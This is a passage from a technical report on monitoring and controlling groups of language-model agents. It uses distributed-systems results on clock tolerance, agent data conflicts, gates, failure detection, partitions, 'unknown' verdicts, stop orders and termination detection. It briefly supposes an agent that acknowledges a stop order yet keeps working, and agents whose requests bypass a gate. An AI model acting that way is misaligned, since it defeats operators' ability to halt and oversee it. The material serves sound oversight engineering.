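In large groups, the false-alarm rate falls sharply as the tolerance increases over a fairly narrow range. With 50 processes whose conditions each become true about once a second, most alarms are false if the tolerance is below about 3 seconds, and most are real if it is above about 6. Clocks usually agree to well within 3 seconds. Even with two such processes and a tolerance of 10 ms, the formula predicts that 99% of alarms are false. A monitor meant to detect brief, rare overlaps should therefore use timestamps whenever it has a sound limit on their error.

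The second part of the study considers a monitor that uses timestamps but assumes the wrong tolerance. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real, and *recall* is the share of real cases that it reports. If the assumed tolerance is too large, recall is perfect but precision falls, and if it is too small, the reverse happens. For 20 processes and a β of 1%, the study's formula gives these values:

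| Real tolerance | Assumed tolerance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 250 ms | 32% | 100% |
| 200 ms | 150 ms | 100% | 13% |
| 1,000 ms | 1,250 ms | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1,000 ms | 750 ms | 100% | 99% |

An error of 25% in the tolerance ruins the results in the first two rows and hardly matters in the last two. With a tolerance of 200 ms, the 20 conditions rarely all hold closely enough together in time, and near misses are common, so a small change in the limit changes the count a great deal. With a tolerance of a second, nearly every reported cut is well within the limit. For two processes and a real tolerance of 200 ms, the same errors would leave precision at 94% and recall at 90%. A question about A and B alone is therefore much less sensitive to a wrong tolerance than a question about the whole group.

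The study counts a case as real if the true tolerance allows it, so even a monitor with perfect precision can report overlaps that did not occur. The model's conditions are also random, whereas agents that respond to the same instruction are likely to act at similar times. The study tested several kinds of correlation and found that the formula still fitted reasonably well after adjustments to *n* and β, but it did not test a working system.

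Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues recommend favouring recall when a condition is rare and the operator must not miss it. The production credential is such a case, so its monitor should use a tolerance that is too large rather than too small, and someone should investigate the extra alarms.

### Conflicts between language-model agents

The search is unnecessary if agents share data only through one store that handles one operation at a time. The store's log puts all the operations in a single order, so the lattice has only one path, and "possibly" and "definitely" are equivalent. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a preprint by an independent researcher, assumes such a store. It divides an agent's work into operations that each read shared data, generate a response and write the result, and defines four main conflicts.

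| Conflict | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent writes a result based on a value that another agent changed in the meantime |
| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that disappeared after the agent chose it |
| Causal cascade | A result stands even though the system has cancelled an earlier result it relied on |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one in which it issued them |

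In the preprint's example of stale generation, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th. No component has failed, and each agent's log looks normal. A monitor can detect the conflict only by comparing times in the store's log, which show that the second agent's write came between the first agent's read and write.

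The detector is a program that checks logs for these patterns. The author used Verus, a tool for proving properties of software, to show that it reports a conflict exactly when the log fits the formal definition. The causal cascade is an exception. If the log doesn't record which results the system cancelled and which relied on them, the detector flags every value that no logged write produced. This catches every cascade that leaves such a trace, but it also flags harmless initial values unless the log records them as writes.

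#### What the proofs assume

The proofs apply to what is in the log. Each entry must list what the agent read and wrote, the values, the times and the available tools. The preprint also assumes that logged writes are genuine and that agents are not adversarial. Its main model excludes replicated data, where two agents might read different copies of the same value, but the preprint treats that case separately.

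The preprint also assumes that a model's input fully determines its output, which is not true of most deployed agents. The proofs about the detector don't depend on this assumption, but the interpretation of its alarms does. The log can prove that an agent used an old value, but not that the agent would have acted differently with the new one.

One study reran agents' prompts with the newer value to measure how often it would have changed their decisions. In a controlled task, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, the rate depended on the agent's job. A reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, an engineer's in 18 of 33, and an editor's in none of 100. The editor was writing a text that didn't depend on the old value. A language model judged whether the decisions in the recorded sessions differed, and it agreed with a human in 59 of 60 sampled cases. An operator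 can use such measurements to decide which alarms to investigate first.

#### How often conflicts occurred

The preprint reports stale generation at very different rates. All the sessions in the table except the existing records used OpenAI's older model GPT-4o.

| Work | Sessions | With stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Editor and reviewer sharing a document | 100 | 100% |
| Planner followed by executor | 100 | 1% |
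| Three agents handling a support ticket | 100 | 35% |
| Five workflows without shared data | 500 | 0% |
| One workflow with a shared workspace | 100 | 90% |
| Existing records of agent failures | 600 | 0% |

The author designed the first three tasks to produce different rates. The editor and reviewer could hardly avoid a conflict because both had to read the document before either wrote to it. The next six workflows follow published examples for popular frameworks. The existing records come from a collection of 1,242, of which the author could convert 600 into the required format. Few of those had agents reading and writing the same data in the way stale generation requires. The results therefore don't show how common such conflicts are in practice, but they suggest that the risk depends mainly on whether agents can change shared data while others are using it.

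A monitor shouldn't rely on the agents' conversation records, because they can show steps in the wrong order. LangGraph's standard component for running tools starts all the calls from one model response at the same time. In one test, agents had to set up a database in five steps, the last of which opened it to live traffic. GPT-4o mini issued several calls at once in all 30 trials, and in 22 of them the steps took effect in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time and never had the problem. Whenever a model issued several calls at once, the conversation record listed the results in the intended order, even if the steps had taken effect in a different one. The tools and their delays were simulated, so the 22 cases are weak evidence of real failure rates, but the misleading record results from how the component works.

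Mieczkowski and colleagues counted conflicts in teams of coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each team had 20 small programming tasks. When the agents chose their own tasks, three kinds of conflict occurred: agents edited the same file at once, replaced a file that a teammate had written earlier, or attempted a task before its prerequisites were finished. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests per run, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks were assigned in advance. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting task in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to use three.

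The main text says that agents editing at the same time silently overwrote each other's work, but the appendix describes a lock that blocked edits to a file another agent held. Some of the recorded conflicts may therefore be attempted edits that the lock blocked. The difference in failed tests doesn't depend on how the researchers classified those attempts.

### When to use a gate instead

A monitor can report a violation only after it has happened, because logs take time to arrive. If the damage is hard to undo, as with a duplicate payment or a deleted database, it is better to prevent the violation with a *gate*, a single program that agents must go through to use the resource. A gate for the production credential would let one agent use it at a time. The gate can enforce this from its own state, without collecting reports from the agents, and we can answer the question about A and B directly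 from its log.

The gate has to control the use of the password as well as its release. If the gate gives A the password, A can keep using it after returning it, or pass it to B through an unrecorded channel. It is safer for the gate to keep the password and make the calls to the live system itself.

A gate on shared data can work in two ways. It can *lock* the data from the time an agent reads it until that agent writes its result, which keeps other agents waiting during a long model call. Or it can let all the agents work at once, and the gate checks each write when it arrives. If another agent has since changed something the writing agent read, the gate rejects the write and that agent has to try again.

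*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* compares both methods on the three designed tasks. Locking eliminated stale generation. It raised the cost of the support-ticket task by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but added little on the other two. Where the difference was measurable, checking writes added at most about 8% to the number of tokens, the units of text that models process. In a separate test with heavy competition for the same data, each rejected write required about one extra model response. Checking writes is therefore a good default when conflicts are uncommon.

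The version of write-checking in the main comparison still allowed stale generation in 3% of the support-ticket sessions. It didn't check read-only operations, even though an agent can read an old value and pass its conclusion on in a message. In the editing task, both methods avoided the conflict by discarding the reviewer's work in every session. A gate should return rejected work to the agent, or the operator will lose it without noticing.

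Assigning tasks in advance can make a gate unnecessary because agents no longer compete for the same files. In experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams with assigned tasks worked at a median of 1.36 times the speed of a single agent, while teams that chose their own tasks worked at 0.88 times. But when tasks are assigned, no other agent takes over from a slow one. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds per round with assigned tasks and 1.42 seconds when agents chose their own.

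Detection is the better choice when mistakes are easy to repair, as with conflicting drafts in a version-control system, or when the condition involves services that no single gate can control. A gate can also fail, and everyone who needs the resource then has to wait. Even with a gate, an operator should compare the gate's log with the live system's access log, since a request that appears only in the access log must have bypassed the gate.

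## Can a monitor tell a failed agent from a slow one?

Snapshots, pauses and gates can all get stuck when an agent stops answering. Suppose agent B normally reports to the monitor after each step, and the monitor has heard nothing from it for five minutes. There are at least four possible explanations:

- B has crashed.
- B is still working on a long step.
- B finished the step, but the network lost its report.
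- A break in the network, called a *partition*, separates B from the monitor, and B is still working with the agents on its own side.

If B has crashed, another agent should take over its task, but if B is only slow, reassigning the task will leave two agents doing the same job. In an asynchronous system, the monitor can't tell which of the four explanations for B's silence is true, because it has received the same messages in each case. Asking B doesn't settle the matter either. A reply proves that B was running when it sent the reply, but if no reply comes, the monitor still can't tell why B is silent.

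If B's program crashes but its machine keeps running, the operating system can report that the program has ended. A crash is hard to tell from slowness when the machine or its connection fails too.

### What the agreement theorem proves

This ambiguity matters most when several participants must decide together, such as three monitors choosing whether to give B's task to another agent. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous group if even one member may crash. This holds even if the network delivers every message exactly once and no member sends false messages. It also holds even when the protocol has to meet only three modest conditions: members never decide differently, both "yes" and "no" are possible outcomes, and at least one member eventually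 decides.

For the proof, we call a state *open* if the group could still reach either decision. The argument has two parts:

1. *Some starting state is open.* Otherwise, some sets of starting votes would always lead to "yes" and all others to "no". We can turn one kind into the other by changing one vote at a time, so at some point a single member's vote changes the outcome. But if that member crashes before doing anything, the others never learn its vote and must decide the same way in both cases.
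2. *From an open state, any waiting message can be delivered, perhaps after some other steps, so that the state is still open.* Otherwise, there would be two states one step apart such that delivering the message in the first leads to "no" and in the second to "yes". If a different member takes that step, the step and the delivery can happen in either order with the same result, so the outcomes can't differ. If the recipient takes it, the others must be able to decide without the recipient, in case it has crashed. Their decision then can't depend on whether it took the step.

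Repeating the second part forever gives a run in which no member crashes and every message arrives, but no member ever decides. The protocol gets stuck because it must always allow for the possibility that a silent member has crashed.

The theorem doesn't show that agreement usually fails, and Fischer and colleagues write that it doesn't rule out solving such problems in practice. They suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or protocols that finish only with probability 1. The theorem also has little bearing on a single monitor, which doesn't have to agree with anyone. Nor does it prove that a dead process can't be told from a slow one, because it assumes this.

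### Failure detectors

A *failure detector* gives each process a list of other processes that it suspects have crashed. The list may be wrong, and the detector may later remove a process from it. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) classifies detectors by two properties. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. *Accuracy* limits how often it suspects processes that are still working. Either property is easy to achieve alone, completeness by always suspecting every process and accuracy by never suspecting any.

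Two of their eight classes matter most here. Both require every working process to end up permanently suspecting every crashed one.

| Class | Accuracy | Timing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No process comes under suspicion before it crashes | Known limits on message delay and processing speed, always in force |
| Eventually perfect | After some point, no working process suspects another | Limits exist, but may be unknown and may hold only from some unknown moment onward |

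The weakest of the eight classes requires only that each crashed process eventually be permanently suspected by at least one working process, and that at least one working process eventually be free of suspicion. Chandra and Toueg show that this is enough for a group to reach agreement if a majority of its members keep working. Therefore, no detector can guarantee even this much in a fully asynchronous system, because that would contradict the agreement theorem.

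An eventually perfect detector can be built from *heartbeats*, short messages that each agent sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the monitor receives no heartbeat from B within a time limit, it suspects B. If a heartbeat from B arrives later, the monitor stops suspecting B and raises the time limit for B.

Suppose B's heartbeats are never more than 90 seconds apart, but the monitor isn't programmed with that figure. It starts with a limit of 60 seconds and adds one second each time it wrongly suspects B. After at most 30 mistakes, the limit reaches 90 seconds and the mistakes stop. If B crashes, its heartbeats end, so the monitor eventually suspects B and continues to suspect it permanently.

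The monitor can't determine when it has made its last mistake, though. A protocol that only has to finish eventually can still work, but an operator who has to act on a suspicion today has no guarantee that it is correct.

### The cost of a time limit

Suppose 1,000 agents each take one step a minute, and 1% of steps last longer than 60 seconds. If the monitor suspects every agent whose step exceeds 60 seconds, it raises about ten false suspicions a minute, or 600 an hour, even if no agent has failed. If each agent crashes once in 1,000 hours on average, there is about one real crash an hour, so only about one suspicion in 600 is correct.

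A longer limit reduces false suspicions but delays the response to real crashes. How much it helps depends on how common very long steps are. The table compares two invented cases. In the first, very long steps are rare, and each extra minute divides the share of steps over the limit by 100. In the second, they are more common, and doubling the limit divides that share by only 4.

The table also shows the agents' estimated lost time. The estimate assumes that the operator restarts every suspected agent, which wastes the time already spent on the step, and that 20 other agents wait whenever an agent has really crashed.

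| Limit | False suspicions per hour, long steps rare | Agent-minutes lost per hour | False suspicions per hour, long steps common | Agent-minutes lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 620 | 600 | 620 |
| 2 minutes | 6 | 52 | 150 | 340 |
| 5 minutes | almost none | 100 | 24 | 220 |
| 10 minutes | almost none | 200 | 6 | 260 |

The best of these limits is two minutes in the first case and five in the second, although the two groups look the same at 60 seconds. An operator therefore needs to know how long the slowest steps take, which an average or median doesn't show. Language-model agents are probably closer to the second case, because a few of their steps run test suites or large downloads that take far longer than a model call. The software that runs an agent can report which tool the agent has called, so the monitor can set a separate limit for each kind of step.

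The time limit should also depend on what the system does when it suspects a process. Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with Isis, a toolkit for building distributed programs, which effectively forced any suspected process to crash by removing it from its group. Isis never seemed to make a mistake from the applications' point of view, but each false suspicion removed a working process. Its time limits therefore had to be close to the worst case, and were more than ten seconds in the version they describe. If a false suspicion only causes a delay, the limit can be close to the average case.

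An operator of agents can use both kinds of limit. After a short silence, the monitor can check the machine and look for recent activity. After a long one, it can make the gates refuse B's requests and then give the task to another agent. Whether B was dead or slow then matters little, because a slow B that comes back can't use anything the gates control.

### Heartbeats and evidence of progress

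A heartbeat proves only that the code that sends it is working. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a server whose request handler is stuck while its heartbeat module runs normally. The server looks healthy to the error-handling software, but its clients get no service. Huang and Li (2024), in slides also titled *Gray Failure*, show a process with 233 active threads, many of which do separate jobs, and warn that a process that appears alive may have serious problems.

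A monitor can easily mistake a failed language-model agent for a slow one, because the software around the agent can keep sending heartbeats while a model call hangs or the agent reads the same file again and again. Meiklejohn's list of failures that other agents have to detect includes agents that reach their context limit or stop responding in the middle of a task. He gives no rates for these failures, so an operator would have to estimate them from the group's own logs.

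A monitor can look for several kinds of evidence, each of which shows more than the one before:

- A heartbeat shows that the agent's software is running.
- A completed model call or tool call shows that the agent can still take steps.
- A new version of a file, or a test that used to fail and now passes, shows that the steps are changing something.

Even the last kind can mislead, because an agent may repeatedly make and undo the same change. Some useful work, such as reading a large codebase, also leaves no visible result for a while. Twenty minutes without visible progress is therefore a good reason to look at an agent, but not to restart it automatically.

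#### Gray failure

Huang and colleagues define a *gray failure* as one in which at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own observer reports it as healthy. In one of their examples from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, some virtual machines lost most of their network connection because of a fault such as a driver bug. Their heartbeats went through a program on the same physical computer, so they never used the broken connection. The software responsible for detecting failures continued to classify the machines as healthy until customers complained.

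A mistaken diagnosis can also cause other servers to fail. In another case, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the storage manager, which kept sending it data. The server crashed, restarted and crashed again until the manager took it out of service. This reduced the total capacity of the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way.

Redundant network switches don't necessarily prevent delays. If a request needs answers from *m* servers and each answer crosses one of *n* switches at random, the probability that the request depends on a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵐ. With 10 switches and 50 servers, this is 99.5%, so one switch that silently drops some packets can delay almost every request. Likewise, one slow server can delay almost every agent task that waits for 50 tool calls spread randomly over ten servers.

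Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health, testing the system the way its users use it, and combining observations from many components. Huang later presented Panorama, a system that uses ordinary components to observe the components they interact with. For a group of agents, the monitor should therefore collect agent A's records of failed or empty replies from agent B as well as B's own heartbeats. Sending too many test requests, however, can overload a component that is already struggling.

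### What a monitor can report during a partition

Suppose monitors in Frankfurt and Virginia each keep a copy of the group's spending record, and the connection between them breaks. An agent in Frankfurt then spends $200, and the Frankfurt monitor records it. If someone asks the Virginia monitor for the current total, it can either give its old figure, which is now wrong, or wait until the connection returns. It can't do better, because it has received the same messages it would have received if nobody had spent anything.

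Gilbert and Lynch proved the general result, now known as the CAP theorem, in 2002. During a partition, a shared record can't guarantee both *consistency* (every reader gets the latest completed update) and *availability* (every request to a working server gets an answer).

The Virginia monitor can still give a useful answer if it includes the age of its information. The statement "The group had spent $950 by the last update at 12:04" stays true whatever happened in Frankfurt, and it gives a lower bound on the present total. The monitor can report normally on agents it can still reach. For the rest, it can report only their last known states, not whether they are still working or have broken a rule since.

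Partitions are especially dangerous when monitors can act, because the monitors on each side may conclude that the agents on the other side have crashed and start replacements. The usual safeguard is to let monitors reassign work only if they are in contact with a majority of all the monitors. If five monitors split into groups of three and two, only the group of three can act. If they split into groups of two, two and one, no group can act until some connections return.

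### Reporting "unknown"

A single monitor has a similar problem if it must answer by a deadline. Suppose a rule forbids the group from copying customer records and then uploading them to an outside site. The monitor has received a report that A copied the records, but it has received nothing from B. B may have uploaded them without its report arriving, or it may have done nothing. Whether the monitor reports a violation or no violation, it is wrong in one of these cases.

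Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, use this argument to prove that a monitor can't have all three of the following properties if an attacker can block reports:

- It never gives a wrong verdict.
- It never answers "unknown".
- It always answers by the deadline.

The result applies to violations that require events from at least two agents to prove. It doesn't hold if message delays have a known limit, or if the monitor can wait as long as necessary. It also assumes that agents don't falsify their reports. Under that assumption, the monitor can prove a violation from the evidence it has received, even if other records are missing, but it needs a complete set of records to prove that there was no violation.

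The monitor can reduce the number of "unknown" verdicts by checking whether its records are complete. If each agent numbers its events and the monitor has events 7 and 9 from agent B, it can detect that event 8 is missing. This check can't detect a missing last event, because there is no later number to show the gap. Kekatos and colleagues therefore have each agent regularly send the number of its latest event and the time. Once the monitor has all of B's events up to that number, its record of B is complete up to that time. It can then report, for example, "no violation up to 12:04:30", where 12:04:30 is the earliest such time among the agents the rule applies to.

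A test of the method used a simulated group of four surveillance drones with a language model as planner. The test runs contained nine violations, and some included a lost report or a jammed drone. Monitors that each watched a single drone missed all nine, and a central monitor that ignored missing evidence wrongly gave the all-clear for three. The new method never wrongly gave the all-clear. In a separate test of reporting overhead, it answered "unknown" at 26 of 69 checks, which is a substantial drawback of avoiding false assurance.

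The extra messages took 24 bytes per drone per reporting period, compared with 340 bytes for the event reports. At that rate, 1,200 agents would send about 29 KB per period. Without the extra messages, the monitor gave a false all-clear at 25 of 72 checks. The test group was small and the researchers simulated the timing, so the results support the design but don't show how often the monitor would return "unknown" for a large group.

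A monitor also needs records of departures, because an agent that has properly finished and one that an attacker has silenced both stop sending. Even a perfect test of which agents are reachable can't tell them apart. Kekatos and colleagues solve this by having agents send a numbered record when they join or leave. Groups that constantly start and end sub-agents would need such records most.

A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict even when a record is missing. *Failure-aware Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zalinescu, 2015) presents a monitor for timing rules that uses a third truth value where information is missing and fills in these gaps as information arrives, even out of order. In the earlier code review, a merge requires both a passed test and a security clearance. If the Security agent has refused clearance, the requirement is not met, even if the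 test report is missing. If Security has given clearance, the answer remains unknown until the test report arrives.

Sometimes a monitor can narrow the answer further. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (Ganguly and Bonakdarpour, 2023) describes monitors that calculate every value a result could have, given the clock uncertainty. If one input is 3 or 5 and another is 1 or 3, their sum is 4, 6 or 8, so the monitor can already rule out a total above 10. But the method assumes that monitors never fail and no messages get lost.

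### When the monitors themselves crash

Large groups often have local coordinators that collect reports from nearby agents and forward them to a central monitor. If a coordinator fails permanently, any reports it has not forwarded may be lost. Kekatos and colleagues found that whether the monitor can detect this loss depends on who numbers the events. If the coordinator numbers them, its replacement starts a new series, so the missing reports leave no visible gap. In their simulation, the monitor then gave false all-clears for 22 checks, until the end of the run. If the agents number their own events, the monitor can detect the gap when the affected agent next reports, which took 7 checks in the simulation. Only limiting verdicts to the period with complete records avoided false all-clears entirely.

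The missing reports can be recovered if a copy exists, so agents should keep each report until the central monitor confirms its arrival. When agents deleted reports after the coordinator's confirmation instead, the central monitor could not reach a final verdict in any of the six test runs.

Several equal monitors can also combine their verdicts, but then two possible verdicts may not be enough. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, studied *n* monitors that each observe one agent. Each monitor writes down what it observed, reads what the others have written so far, and gives an opinion. It can't wait for the others, because any of them may have crashed. Together, the opinions must show whether the combined observations of all the monitors that took part satisfy the rule being checked.

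In their main example, all the agents have to name the same leader, and that leader must be one of the agents taking part. A monitor gives one of three opinions:

- *Red* if it sees agents naming different leaders
- *Green* if they all name the same leader and it sees that leader's own report
- *Orange* if they all name the same leader but that leader's report is missing

The agents satisfy the rule if at least one monitor answers green and none answers red. Suppose agent 1 names agent 2. Agent 1's monitor sees no other reports and answers orange. Agent 2 then names itself, so its monitor answers green, and the rule holds. If agent 3 then names itself, its monitor answers red, and the rule no longer holds. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no method that limits monitors to two possible answers works for this rule.

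The number of opinions depends on how often additional reports can reverse the verdict. The *alternation number* of a rule is the length of the longest sequence of growing sets of reports in which the verdict changes at every step. In the leader example it is 3, because the verdict goes from "broken" to "satisfied" and back to "broken". For *n* monitors, the paper gives these bounds:

- Any rule with alternation number *k* needs at most *k* + 1 opinions.
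- For every *k* from 1 to *n* − 1, there is a rule with alternation number *k* that needs at least *k* opinions.
- For *k* = *n*, there is a rule that needs *n* + 1 opinions.

With 1,200 monitors, some rules would therefore need 1,201 different opinions, though many useful rules need far fewer. If a rule requires only that all agents name the same leader, two opinions are enough, because once two agents disagree, no later report can undo the violation. By contrast, whether every request has an answer can change with each report, as new requests and answers are discovered.

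Unlike "unknown", these extra opinions tell whoever combines them how much each monitor had seen, so that the combined verdict is always definite. Where bandwidth allows, a monitor can simply send the reports it used along with its verdict.

The bounds apply when each agent produces one value and doesn't change it, a restriction that *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025) also points out. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues extend the approach to rules about sequences of events over time in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*. They show that 2⌈*k*/2⌉ + 4 truth values are enough for a rule with alternation number *k*, where ⌈*k*/2⌉ is half of *k* rounded up. For *k* = 3, eight truth values are enough.

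## Can an operator know that every agent has stopped?

An operator who finds that a group of agents is doing damage may order them all to stop. The operator may then want to confirm any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator sent the order to every agent | The operator's own log |
| Every agent received the order | An acknowledgement from each agent |
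| Every agent stopped | A confirmation for each agent, sent after it stopped |
| Everyone knows that every agent stopped | A further message to each participant |

An agent that receives an order to stop during a ten-minute test may acknowledge it at once and keep working until the test ends. The software that runs the agent should confirm that it has stopped, because an agent that can still send messages has not stopped. That software also has to keep the agent from resuming, or the confirmation will soon be out of date.

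An agent that hasn't confirmed a stop order may have stopped anyway. The operator can safely repeat the order, because stopping an agent twice has the same effect as stopping it once.

### The two generals

Sending more messages can't make everyone certain that everyone else is certain. Halpern and Moses explain why in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), using a puzzle from the computer scientist Jim Gray.

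Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends General B a proposal to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, but knows that A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A has the same problem with that message.

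No number of messages is enough. Suppose a method guaranteed that the generals would attack only together, and consider the attack that took the fewest delivered messages. The general who sent the last message attacked without knowing whether it had arrived, and so would also have attacked if the enemy had captured the messenger. The other general would then have had to attack without that message, so an attack could have happened with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the attack with the fewest. The smallest number can't be zero either, because the generals have no plan to attack until a message arrives.

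This argument applies only if the generals insist on certainty. Halpern and Moses note that if messengers get through often enough, a simple method can make it very likely that when one general attacks, the other does too.

### Why messages can't create common knowledge

Halpern and Moses show that the generals would need common knowledge of the attack, which means that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Each message adds at most one level of this knowledge, so the generals can reach any given level if enough messages arrive, but they can never reach all of them.

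Common knowledge also has to begin for every agent at the same instant. If one agent knows that a fact is common knowledge, so do all the others. What an agent knows depends only on its own history, so every agent's history has to change at the moment the fact becomes common knowledge.

Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can get lost, or can take any length of time to arrive, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge with no messages arriving. For example, if all the agents could read one perfect clock, it would become common knowledge at five o'clock that it was five o'clock. But an operator's decision to stop the agents can't become common knowledge this way.

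Even reliable messages aren't enough if their delay varies slightly. Suppose that an order from the operator to agent B always arrives, either immediately or after exactly one second, and that it doesn't say when the operator sent it. B knows of the order as soon as it arrives, but the operator can be sure that B knows only one second after sending it. B can be sure that the operator knows this only one second after receiving the order. That may be two seconds after the operator sent it, so the operator has to wait two seconds to be sure that B has reached this second level of knowledge. Every further level of "the operator knows that B knows" takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge.

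If the delay were always exactly one second, the order would become common knowledge one second after it was sent. The same would happen if the order included its sending time and both sides read the same perfect clock. Real clocks and networks are never that exact, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems can't gain common knowledge.

### Weaker forms with time limits

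Computers and people still coordinate, because most tasks don't require everyone to act at the same instant. Halpern and Moses define three weaker forms of common knowledge for such tasks. In the first, ε-common knowledge, ε is the length of a time interval, not a clock error.

| Form | When everyone comes to know the fact | What is enough to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Within an interval of length ε | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of its first arrival |
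| Eventual common knowledge | At some time, with no limit | A broadcast that always reaches everyone eventually |
| Timestamped common knowledge | When their own clocks read *T* | Known limits on message delay and clock difference |

In each form, everyone also comes to know, in the same sense, that the others are in this state.

Suppose an operator sends a stop order at 12:00:00. If the order always arrives within 2 seconds and the clocks differ by at most 0.1 seconds, every agent will have received it by the time its own clock reads 12:00:02.1. The operator can therefore set 12:00:02.1 as the stopping time in the order. The agents will then begin to stop within 0.1 seconds of one another, although a long step may still delay some of them.

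In an asynchronous system, messages can create eventual common knowledge but not ε-common knowledge. If messages can be lost permanently, the generals can't even guarantee that when one attacks, the other eventually will too.

### Why acknowledgements are usually enough

An operator who wants to stop a group of agents has an easier problem than the generals, who will not act without each other, because each agent can stop regardless of what the others do. Only the operator needs to know that every agent has stopped before taking the next step, such as restoring a damaged database, and a confirmation for each agent is enough to establish that.

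Halpern and Moses distinguish between discovering a fact and publishing it. Once all the agents have stopped, the software around each one can confirm that its own agent has stopped. The group then has all the necessary information, though possibly no single participant has all of it. An operator who collects all the confirmations discovers that the whole group has stopped. For 1,200 agents, this takes 1,200 orders and 1,200 confirmations. Publishing the fact to everyone would take more messages and would rarely be useful.

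Stopping one agent without another can cause damage. If agent A copies customer orders into a new database and agent B deletes them from the old one, stopping only A could lose orders. The operator can avoid this by stopping B and waiting for confirmation before stopping A. If neither agent can safely run without the other, stopping both at an agreed clock time shortens the dangerous period but may not eliminate it.

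### Detecting that all work has ended

A stop order goes to the agents on the operator's list, but the list may be out of date if agents start sub-agents. An operator may also want to know when a group of agents, left to finish its task, is done. Both problems require *termination detection*.

By the usual definition, work has terminated when every process is idle and no message is in transit (Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, 2006, *Termination Detection in an Asynchronous Distributed System with Crash-Recovery Failures*). The second condition is necessary because a message can wake an idle process.

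Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) devised a method for work that starts with one agent and spreads to others. Every message that gives an agent work must eventually be matched by a *signal* back to the sender. Each agent counts the signals it owes and the signals it awaits, and is *engaged* while either count is above zero. The agents follow these rules:

1. When an agent sends a message, it adds one to the signals it awaits. Only the agent that started the work may send a message without owing a signal.
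2. When an agent receives a message, it adds one to the signals it owes. If it was not engaged, it also notes the sender as its *engager*.
3. An agent keeps one signal for its engager until last. It sends that signal only when it has no more work and awaits no signals itself.

The agent that started the work can detect that all the work has ended when it has nothing more to hand out and is not waiting for any signals.

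In the following example, agent P gives tasks to its three children, A, B and C. B starts two more agents, D and E. After A has finished, D asks A to check a file.

| Event | Working | P awaits | B awaits | D awaits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P sends tasks to A, B and C, which begin work | A, B, C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B starts D and E, then has no more work of its own | A, C, D, E | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A and C finish and signal P | D, E | 1 | 2 | 0 |
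| E finishes and signals B | D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D sends A a request, then has no more work | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A receives the request | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A checks the file and signals D | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D signals B | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B signals P | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While D's request is in transit, all six agents are idle. A monitor that asked each of them whether it was working would get six truthful answers and wrongly conclude that the work had ended. P doesn't make this mistake because it is still waiting for a signal from B. The method requires one signal for each message, so six here.

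P's conclusion is reliable because the engaged agents form a tree with P at the root, where each agent's parent is its engager. An agent can't signal its engager while it is still awaiting signals, so it can't leave the tree before the agents below it do. If P awaits no signals, it has no children in the tree, so no other agent is engaged. No request can be in transit either, because its sender would still be awaiting a signal.

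P also can't wait forever once the work has ended. Suppose all signalling stopped while some agents still owed signals. By the rules, each of them would owe exactly one and await at least one, so no agent would owe more than it awaited. But every missing signal counts once as owed and once as awaited, so the total owed equals the total awaited, and each agent must owe as many as it awaits. Since P owes no signals, it can't still be waiting for any.

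An operator can send a stop order down the same tree. Each agent's software then starts no new work, forwards the order to the agents it is waiting for, and signals when they have stopped. B counts D from the moment it sends D's task, so the order can't miss D while D is still starting up. To forward the order, the software needs a list of the agents it is waiting for, although a count is enough to detect termination.

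#### Crashes and restarts

Dijkstra and Scholten's method doesn't handle crashes. If D crashes before signalling B, B and P wait forever, and P never announces the end. P still won't announce it too early, as long as crashed agents stay down.

B could stop waiting for D if it knew that D had crashed. *On termination detection in crash-prone distributed systems with failure detectors* (Mittal, Freiling and colleagues, 2008) uses this idea to make any termination detection method tolerate crashes, even if only one process survives, as long as all processes can message each other directly. The change adds no overhead until the first crash. But it requires a perfect failure detector, which reports every crash and never reports a working process as crashed.

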